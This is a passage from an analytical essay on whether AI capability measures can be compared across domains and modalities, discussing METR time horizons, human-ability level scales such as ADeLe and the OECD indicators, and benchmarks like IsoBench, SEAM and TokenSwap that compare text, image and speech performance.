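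Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, an overall score of 50% implies a horizon of one hour, and a score of 73% implies four hours. If the true slope is 1.2, a score of 73% implies only about 2 hours and 45 minutes. METR had this problem with the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, whose slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut overstated how fast horizons were growing there. The shortcut was more accurate on METR's own tasks, where its estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

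The results, as of mid-2025, varied enormously between domains:

| Domain | 50% time horizon of the best models | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use, such as clicking through websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar, but about two years behind |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured by a different method | doubling about every 20 months |
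| Questions about videos | none that METR considered meaningful | – |

By this measure, the best models of 2025 could do software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but computer-use tasks of only a minute or two. This fits the common observation that models that could write a program struggled to book a flight. But part of the gap may come from the tools. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubted that inaccurate clicks could explain the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure.

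The minutes in these domains also came from different kinds of evidence. METR had timed people on most of its own tasks. For OSWorld it used the lengths of demonstrations, and for one set of mathematics problems a METR researcher timed himself. For a mock version of the AIME, a contest for strong school mathematicians, it estimated how a contestant should divide three hours among 15 questions, then adjusted for how often contestants would fail. With this adjustment, a 25-minute question that one contestant in ten solves becomes a task of about 250 minutes. METR did not adjust its software tasks this way, so "200 minutes" may not mean the same thing in the two domains.

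### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (a slope below 0.25).

An even lower slope, 0.1, shows why. A model that completes 60% of one-minute tasks then has a horizon of 17 minutes, while one that completes 70% has a horizon of almost six hours. A ten-point difference in success rate becomes a twentyfold difference in measured capability, although neither model is much worse at long tasks than at short ones.

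Video length was a poor measure of difficulty on video benchmarks. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. Because long videos may just contain more irrelevant footage, METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which gives the length of the relevant clips for its 3,000 questions. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero.

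METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. A question may require finding three moments in a film, however long the film is. Debugging a large program is different because each fix can reveal another problem and one mistake can ruin the result. Video length may also be a poor stand-in for human time, since people can skip through a recording. Timing people as they answer the questions might give a usable horizon, but METR found no such data.

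The other failure is on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. The success of OpenAI's o1 model on these jobs had no significant correlation with price. This failure is more surprising because price should reflect working hours, and METR's own programming tasks show a strong link between hours and difficulty. A METR researcher still couldn't explain the result six months later.

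The time a task takes a person is a common unit of difficulty only in domains where it predicts how difficult the task is for models, and researchers have to check this separately in each domain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a study by Mertens and colleagues found only a weak link between the two across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

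Nguyen and Fithian also examined METR's software tasks, where human time and difficulty for models are strongly linked overall. They re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, allowing difficulty to rise with human time along any smooth curve instead of assuming a straight line. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Other domains may have flat stretches at different task lengths, in which case a tenfold increase in biology could be a larger or smaller improvement than the same increase in software.

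### Software and cybersecurity since 2025

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The new set includes 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. The change raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 days on the old one. If revising the tasks within one domain can change a horizon by half, we can learn very little from a difference of that size between domains.

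In the same month, a researcher on the original paper published a note for METR on what horizons can't show. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was then about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. The researcher had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The researcher also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

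Time horizons have since become harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the results using a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

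The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment and can't be scored automatically. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A person might design a useful evaluation in less than a week, so a one-week horizon for software can't be applied even to closely related work.

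Cybersecurity has the most independent estimates, and they show how much the set-up matters. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, far below METR's software figures. Its human times came largely from hacking competitions, where the recorded time is the fastest team's. The author conceded that this could explain much of the gap. If ordinary experts took ten times as long, the same models would have a horizon of about an hour.

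Lyptus Research later worked with ten professional security experts and found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6's horizon in software is 12 hours, but this is weak evidence that the model is four times as capable there. The software estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), while METR tries to give models enough to reach their best performance.

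Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that without the limit, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It also measures horizons at 80% reliability instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, compared with 122 minutes at 50% in METR's original software tests. Most of this gap comes from the stricter standard, because with a slope of 0.6, 122 minutes at 50% becomes about 25 minutes at 80%.

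### Human times without humans

Timing experts is slow and expensive. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) propose inferring human times from AI models' results. They estimate each task's difficulty by fitting an item response model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. The model is much like the one behind Epoch's index, but it uses single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. For METR's tasks, which have known human times, they then fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time. The line explains 81% of the variance, and one unit of difficulty corresponds to a task about 2.26 times as long. They use this line to infer a human time for any other task from its difficulty.

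The predictions did well where Liu and colleagues could check them. On the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times increased with engineers' rough estimates. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the recorded ones. That figure excludes challenges no model solved, and the fit explained only 45% of the variance. Using inferred times, horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's original result.

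However, both checks come from work close to METR's software tasks. BRIDGE assumes that if two tasks are equally hard for models, they take people equally long, even in different domains. METR's computer-use results contradict this. In 2025, a model with a software horizon of 100 minutes might have had a computer-use horizon of two minutes. Since the model would have a 50% success rate on tasks at either horizon, BRIDGE would rate them as equally difficult and predict that people need 100 minutes for a two-minute task on a website.

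I think BRIDGE is a reasonable way to fill in missing times within software and related work. It can't show that horizons in two distant domains are comparable, because it takes the relationship between difficulty and minutes from one domain and applies it to the other.

### Is the exponential growth in the models or in the minutes?

Horizons have grown exponentially in nearly every domain that METR examined. One explanation is that models are improving exponentially. Another is that people's completion times rise exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady improvement looks exponential when we measure it in human time.

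Suppose tasks come in levels of difficulty, and people take 1 minute at the first level, 4 at the second, 16 at the third and 64 at the fourth. A model that climbs one level a year progresses steadily, but its horizon quadruples every year. Some evidence suggests that human times behave like this. Psychologists often find that completion times are distributed symmetrically around their median on a logarithmic scale, and that a more able person is faster by a constant factor rather than a constant number of minutes. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of a model's horizon also rises almost linearly with the share of tasks it completes, with the horizon doubling roughly every six percentage points.

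Treating horizons as a direct measure of capability also has odd consequences. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. By that measure, the increase of about seven hours would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

METR argued in a January note that doubling a model's time horizon does not double how much work gets automated, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. This weakens the argument that, because employers pay for time, a model that can do jobs twice as long may be twice as useful.

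This argument doesn't affect claims that two horizons are equal, because equal horizons are still equal after we take logarithms. But it undermines comparisons of speed. Suppose human times quadruple with each level in software but only double in another domain. If a model improves by one level a year in both, its horizon will double every six months in software and every 12 months in the other domain. Its progress would look twice as fast in software only because human times grow faster with each level there.

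### One hour of software, one hour of biology

If a model has a one-hour horizon in both software and biology, whether it is equally capable in the two depends on which people the testers timed. METR timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and those who did software tasks had more experience than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If testers timed fast programmers and slow biologists, the ratio between the two domains could be wrong by a factor of about five. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the software horizons by another 28% to 47%. Neither problem could account for the gap between software and computer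 use, which was at least fortyfold.

A minute is the same length in every domain, but the time a task takes depends on who does it. Timing a different group of biologists would change every biology time and leave the software times as they are, much as if we had doubled every biology time. For two domains to share a unit, testers need groups of people who are equally expert in each, and judging whether they are equally expert requires another comparison between domains.

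Human time is harder to use as a common unit because it depends on how familiar the person is with the work. METR's tasks come with little context, so it compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. On tasks from METR's codebase, its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, uses time estimates for engineers who already know the code. In biology, a technician who runs a procedure every week might need 20 minutes for it, while an equally qualified colleague might need a day to read up on it. Testers would also have to decide whether to count waiting time, such as a night while cells grow.

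Horizons may also be shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated horizons at 80% success from benchmark results. They were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data on work inside the company implied, and 41 times longer than Google's implied. If software benchmarks are unusually tidy and biology benchmarks aren't, a one-hour horizon in software will again indicate less capability than a one-hour horizon in biology.

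The required reliability can even reverse a comparison. In this invented case, the model has a longer horizon in software, but its success falls more steeply with task length in biology:

| Required success rate | Software horizon (slope 0.6) | Biology horizon (slope 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 98% | 40 seconds | 4 minutes |

The last row assumes the curve holds far from 50%, which is hard to check. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each approximate length. A programmer who can run the code and discard failures may accept a 50% success rate, and by that standard the model is better at software. If a laboratory can't easily check the answers, it may need 98%, and would then find the model better at biology.

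## Can levels based on human ability be matched across skills?

Measuring how long people take to do a task is an indirect way to compare models with people. Asking how many people could do what the model does is more direct. "Better than nine people in ten" seems to mean the same thing in chemistry as in chess.

Levels based on human ability can be norm-referenced, which means they depend on rank within a group, such as the top 10%, or criterion-referenced, which means they depend on a written description of what someone can do. Descriptions are hard to compare across skills. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* gives the example that the number of two-digit numbers a person can remember is a reasonable measure of short-term memory, but nothing relates it to levels of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Ranks are easier to compare, but they don't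 describe what anyone can do, and they change with the group.

### Ranks among adults

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a ranking of progress towards artificial general intelligence. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The chess computer Deep Blue counts as a Virtuoso in one narrow skill.

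The group that counts as "skilled adults" differs from task to task. If nearly every adult counts as skilled at writing short essays, but only serious players count as skilled at chess, then the 90th percentile of skilled adults is a much higher standard in chess.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing AI systems with the same group of people on every faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take tests of ten faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning, and each AI system would get a percentile in each one. So far this is only a plan, and good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a narrower reference, a "well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100%.

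Percentiles don't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample. A system that outscores everyone on both memory and reasoning gets the highest possible rank in both, even if its lead is small in one and huge in the other.

### Grading the questions instead

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") starts from written descriptions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 dimensions on which ADeLe rates how demanding a question is. Eleven are cognitive skills, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it, a measure similar to METR's task lengths.

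Each dimension has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. A well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it. Solving it might require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

A model's ability in one dimension comes from four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and assigns each a level in every dimension.
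2. The model under test answers all the questions.
3. At each level of the chosen dimension, researchers keep only the questions that have no higher level in any other dimension.
4. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

By this method, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding more hard questions would lower this percentage but not the success rate at each level, so the ability would stay about the same. The ability also doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

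Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's grading on 50 questions per dimension. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the levels predict which questions a model will get right. They measured the chance that a question the model answers correctly was given a higher predicted probability of success than one it answers wrongly. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the result was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69. So the levels still help predict success on unfamiliar tests, though less well for the strongest models. For OpenAI's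 o1, the result fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

Good predictions don't show that level 4 means the same in every dimension. Zhou and colleagues made their predictions with decision trees, which split questions at thresholds such as "logical reasoning above level 3". The trees use only the order of levels within each dimension. If we renamed the logic levels 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the trees would split at 30 instead and make nearly the same predictions.

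The ability estimates depend on comparing levels across dimensions, because step 3 keeps or drops questions according to which dimension has the highest level. If we raised every logic level by one, more questions would count as mainly tests of logic, and the model's measured abilities in other dimensions could change too. ADeLe therefore assumes that levels match across dimensions.

### Does level 4 equal level 4?

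The assumption rests on a rule of thumb. In the knowledge dimensions, levels 1 to 5 roughly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues used statistics on how many people reach each stage to estimate that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which is one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They then tried to write the other rubrics to follow the same pattern, but didn't test it on people.

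*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* turns the rule into a definition. If a share p of the world's population would succeed at a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the logarithm. With base 10, each level is ten times rarer than the one below:

| Share of the world's population that would succeed | Level |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.3 |
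| 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

(One person in 1,000 is level 3 here but level 4 by ADeLe's rule of thumb.)

Suppose a model answers half of the chemistry questions that one person in 1,000 could answer, and solves half of the logic puzzles that one person in 20 could solve. With base 10, it is at level 3 in chemistry and level 1.3 in logic. Switching to base 100 would halve both numbers, to 1.5 and 0.65, and the chemistry level would still be higher. Changing the base rescales the levels for every skill by the same factor, whereas the separate scales for mathematics and biology had no such common factor.

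### Estimating the world's success rates

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked five language models to estimate how that population would do. The estimates started from results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and a 13-question test that 168,415 British adults took for the UK Biobank health study.

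For example, one prompt contained a PISA question about walking speed and stated that 19% of the 15-year-olds tested had answered it correctly. It asked what share of all people would answer correctly, taking into account age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

To check such estimates, the researchers gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or people from a single country, and had them predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points from using the subgroup's own rate as the prediction. The correlation between the models' predictions and the true rates was between 0.92 and 0.98.

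On TIMSS, their predictions seem to have made things worse, correlating with the true rates at only 0.53 to 0.71, whereas the countries' own unadjusted rates correlated at 0.83 on average. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but close to zero for another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world, and going from schoolchildren to all of humanity is a larger step than any the researchers could check.

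They then compared the estimated success rates with ADeLe's levels. If the rule of thumb were right, success would become ten times rarer with each level in every dimension. The fitted figures varied widely:

| Dimension | How many times rarer success becomes per level | From level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 10 | 1,000 |
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,100 |
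| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 5 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 |

The fitted lines imply that about 65 times as many people would succeed at a level 4 comprehension question as at a level 4 knowledge question, so the same level can represent different difficulty in different dimensions.

The exact figures are much less certain than the conclusion that the levels don't match. In social cognition, the fit implied that more people would succeed at higher levels, probably because there were too few questions. Multiple-choice questions may also distort the results. Guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, so without a correction the question can't be rated above level 0.6, however hard it is.

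The researchers propose correcting each dimension with its own fitted figure. After doing so, they found that current AI is stronger relative to people in knowledge than in the other dimensions.

### Human groups on the Epoch scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, instead placed people on a scale made for AI models. It used the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and treated each group of people as if it were another model. The results are in the original units of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, not those of the published index:

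| Group | Capability | Human scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 35% on academic knowledge (MMLU), 88% on school science, 80% on trivia |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 22% on hard science outside their field (GPQA Diamond), 97% on basic and 40% on hard mathematics, 72% on computer use |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 70% and 81% on hard science in their field, 90% on academic knowledge |
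| Committee of experts | 2.97 | 35% on very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), 80% on finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on hard mathematics, 90% on image interpretation (GeoBench) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. A rough conversion from the published index would put Claude Fable 5.2 at about 3.7, between the committee and the top performers.

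There is very little human data behind these levels. In hard mathematics, the generalists' 40% is the score of one computer science student, and the top performers' 90% is the score of one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmark's makers estimated the experts' 90% on academic knowledge. The "top performer" combines a champion mathematician with the best player on an image test, and probably no single person could match both.

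The Lab also left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, so the equation gave them a high ability score. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The four-axis version of the index is meant to account for such differences.

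Even with better data, a "domain expert" level wouldn't make two domains comparable. Chemists and lawyers are experts only in their own fields, and the Lab has few scores for people outside their specialties.

### The OECD's five levels

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, cover nine areas, including language, creativity, vision and manipulation (handling objects), each with five levels. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes level 1 as problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 as full equivalence to the corresponding human ability. Experts wrote the descriptions of levels 2 to 4, using their own judgment where no suitable tests existed. In November 2024, they rated the best AI systems at levels 2 to 3.

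Level 5 is defined by human ability, but the levels rise with difficulty for AI. Level 3 in both language and manipulation therefore means that AI has progressed roughly as far from solved problems toward human ability in one as in the other. It doesn't mean that the same number of people could do the tasks. The OECD also acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

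These differences matter when someone combines the levels. In 2026 the OECD published an index of the gap between AI's abilities in the nine areas and the abilities an occupation requires. Any such index needs a rule for weighing one level in language against one level in manipulation, and the level descriptions don't provide one.

### Rare talent and rare training

Defining levels by the share of people who would succeed avoids this problem, but equally rare successes can be very different achievements. About one person in 1,500 speaks Finnish, so understanding a simple Finnish sentence is above level 3 on the world-population scale, even though a five-year-old in Helsinki can do it. Success is rare because few people have learned the language. A logic puzzle at the same level requires rare talent, and most people with years of training in logic would still fail it.

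We could count only people with the relevant training, which would move the Finnish sentence close to level 0. But each skill would then have its own reference group, which raises the same problem as choosing whom to time on a task.

It also matters whether the same few people succeed every time. Suppose 1,000 people are asked 1,000 trivia questions, and each person knows the answer to exactly one, a different one for each person. They are then asked 1,000 questions in a specialised field, where one expert knows every answer and the other 999 people know none. Every question in both sets is at level 3. A model that answers half of each set is at level 3 in both, but it answers 500 times as many trivia questions as any person and only half as many specialised questions as the expert. Human knowledge is spread out somewhat like the trivia, which may partly explain why AI ranks so high in knowledge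 on the corrected scales.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* defends the use of a human population by comparing it to the foot, a unit that can be defined by the average length of human feet and then used to measure anything. Choosing people with longer feet would change every measurement by the same factor, but changing the population for a scale of rarity can affect one skill much more than another. Suppose a chemistry question and a spatial puzzle are both at level 3 for the world's population. Among university graduates, one in 50 might answer the chemistry question and one in 500 might solve the puzzle, so their levels would be 1.7 and 2.7.

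Tasks that nearly everyone can do cause another difficulty. In the Lab's data, average people scored 77% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and 84% on SimpleBench, a test of common sense, while three volunteers got everything right on a test of visual physics. If these rates held for the world's population, all three tests would fall between level 0 and about level 0.1, although they have been hard for AI to different degrees. Burnell and colleagues recommend including tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, but on a scale based on how few people can do a task, a model could improve greatly at these tasks without its level rising noticeably.

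In the scale's defence, equal rarity is at least a definite claim. Once we specify the population and testing conditions, researchers could check a claim such as "level 3 in both skills" by testing enough people. We can also use the levels to estimate how hard it would be to find a person who could do the same task. An employer who picked people at random from the whole world would have to test about 1,000, on average, to find one who could answer a level 3 chemistry question, and just as many for a level 3 logic puzzle. But the levels wouldn't help the employer predict which skill would be quicker to teach.

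## Is a model equally capable when the same task comes as text, image or speech?

Mathematics and biology tests share no problems, so comparing them requires an outside reference point. Comparing modalities is easier because testers can give a model the same problem in two forms, such as a chess position written in letters and drawn as a board. The shared problem serves as the reference point, so if the model succeeds more often with the letters, the reason can't be that the chess was easier.

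Comparing scores on a text benchmark and an image benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the format if the two contain different problems. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) used 697 questions from the American exam for nuclear reactor operators, of which 136 include a figure. Before extra training, the model answered 71.3% of the questions with figures correctly and 47.2% of the others. After extra training and with reference documents to consult, it scored 68.4% on the questions with figures and 82.5% on the others, so its 24-point lead on questions with figures became a 14-point deficit. Neither result shows how well the model reads figures, because the two sets of questions may require different knowledge.

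### One problem in two notations

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, algorithms and games, each with an image version and at least one text version. Claude 3 Opus scored 72.0% on text and 43.3% on images. GPT-4 Turbo scored 18.7 points lower on images than on text, and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 14.9 points lower.

These gaps are between the single image version and the best of several text formats, but accuracy also varied among the text formats. When GPT-4 Turbo had to say who had won a chess game, it was right 85.7% of the time from a list of the moves, 54.3% from a picture of the final board and 50.4% from a standard text code for the same board.

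Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, chose four fields in which experts already use both a written and a visual notation. They wrote 3,200 questions with four options each and tested 21 models. These are the scores of two of the strongest:

| Field | Written form | Visual form | GPT-5, written / visual | Claude Opus 4.1, written / visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | letters and digits | board | 71.0% / 74.6% | 80.6% / 71.8% |
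| Chemistry | string of symbols | structural diagram | 91.0% / 75.8% | 94.5% / 85.1% |
| Music | letter notation | sheet music | 80.6% / 34.3% | 58.1% / 34.8% |
| Graph theory | table of connections | drawing of the network | 79.1% / 68.4% | 97.4% / 39.4% |
| All | | | 80.4% / 63.2% | 82.7% / 57.8% |

Guessing would score 25%, so neither model could do much with sheet music.

Tang and colleagues also counted how often a model chose the same option in both forms. GPT-5 did so on 62.7% of the questions. Given its overall score in each form, we would expect about 53% agreement if success in one form were unrelated to success in the other, and agreement could be at most 83%. So GPT-5 often solves a problem in one form but fails it in the other, and this happens in both directions. Two equal scores could therefore come from quite different sets of solved problems.

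If a model fails on different problems in each form, giving it both should help. GPT-5 solved 99.9% of the graph problems when it had both the table and the drawing. But when *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reran part of IsoBench, adding the image to the text brought little or no improvement.

### The cost of a modality

A small addition to the Rasch model describes such results. If p is the chance of success, then

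ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b − c.

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty as text, and c is the difficulty the modality adds, which is zero for text. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success.

In this invented example, images have a cost of 1 throughout:

| Ability | Difficulty | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
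| 2 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The gap ranges from 3 to 23 percentage points, even though the penalty is constant. It is small when the problem is easy for the model, either because the problem is simple or because the model is strong.

Here c is how much harder a problem is for this model when it is drawn instead of written. If c is 1, a drawn problem of difficulty 0 is as hard for the model as a written problem of difficulty 1. This comparison is meaningful, unlike one between domains with separate scales, because moving the scale's zero doesn't change c and changing the unit doesn't change c's sign. The model is equally capable with text and images on these problems if c is zero.

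It is less clear how much of the loss is due to the model, because a blurred drawing would be hard for anyone to read. One model's results can't show whether the drawings are unclear or the model reads them poorly. If a second model loses only 0.2 on the same drawings, they must be readable, and most of the first model's loss is due to the model itself. People can serve as a reference too. Fu and colleagues included curves that a person can see at a glance to be convex or concave. Claude 3 Opus classified 91.4% of them correctly from the formula and 49.6% from the plot, which is no better than chance.

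### Have the gaps narrowed?

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 1,516 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Each question had a text version and a version in which pictures replaced some of the words, such as "cards" or "gas tank". Every model scored lower on the version with pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. The average drop was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others.

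The last column below gives the cost in log-odds, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Words only | With pictures | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 69.3% | 22.0 points | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 95.2% | 85.6% | 9.6 points | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 88.7% | 8.5 points | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 92.6% | 5.7 points | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.2 points | 0.5 |

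Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the error rate fell from 30.7% to 11.3% with pictures and from 8.7% to 2.8% with words. The gap in percentage points more than halved, and the lower error rate with pictures is a real gain for anyone who uses them. But GPT-4o made 3.5 times as many mistakes with pictures as with words, and GPT-5.2 made four times as many. By this measure, OpenAI's models improved on the questions in both forms, but their disadvantage with pictures relative to words stayed about the same.

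Costs are imprecise when scores are close to 100%, because a few dozen wrong answers then determine them. They also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that an older Gemini model could answer in words. When they rebuilt the test with GPT-5-mini as the filter and retested nine models, the order of the gaps stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points. Its cost rose from 0.5 to 1.8, the same as Claude Opus 4.6's on the rebuilt test, so its apparent advantage in the table probably comes from the filter.

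At least one leading model now does nearly as well on images of printed text as on the text itself. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as pictures of that text. GPT-5.2 scored 92.3% with text and 90.9% with images on MMLU, and 95.8% with text and 96.5% with images on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Smaller models with downloadable weights sometimes lost more than 60 points when given images. Neither study covers models released after early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

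### Text and speech

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, turned 2,931 benchmark questions into speech. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 scored 74.8% in text, while GPT-realtime, OpenAI's model for live conversation, scored 6.1% in speech. But these are different models, and GPT-realtime has to start talking almost at once. Lin and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of modality. The result is useful to someone choosing between the two products, but it doesn't show how either model's score changes between text and speech.

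*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when a customer interrupts them during a service call, such as an insurance claim. Fifteen model configurations each handled the same 428 interruptions twice, once from recordings and once from transcripts. An AI judge compared the model's next reply after each interruption with one from GPT-4o Audio.

A small study can easily miss a real gap, so a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove equality. Salimi and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin in either direction. Six Gemini configurations passed with a margin of two points, so they were equally capable in speech and text at this task to within that margin. Nine configurations of open-weight models had win rates about eight points lower with recordings than with text,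 and they failed even with a margin of five points.

The result doesn't hold for every task. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out what a speaker wanted. Gemini 3 Flash was right 80.1% of the time from recordings and 83.6% from correct transcripts. The gap was larger for the older GPT-4o, which was right 68.3% of the time from recordings and 78.0% from transcripts.

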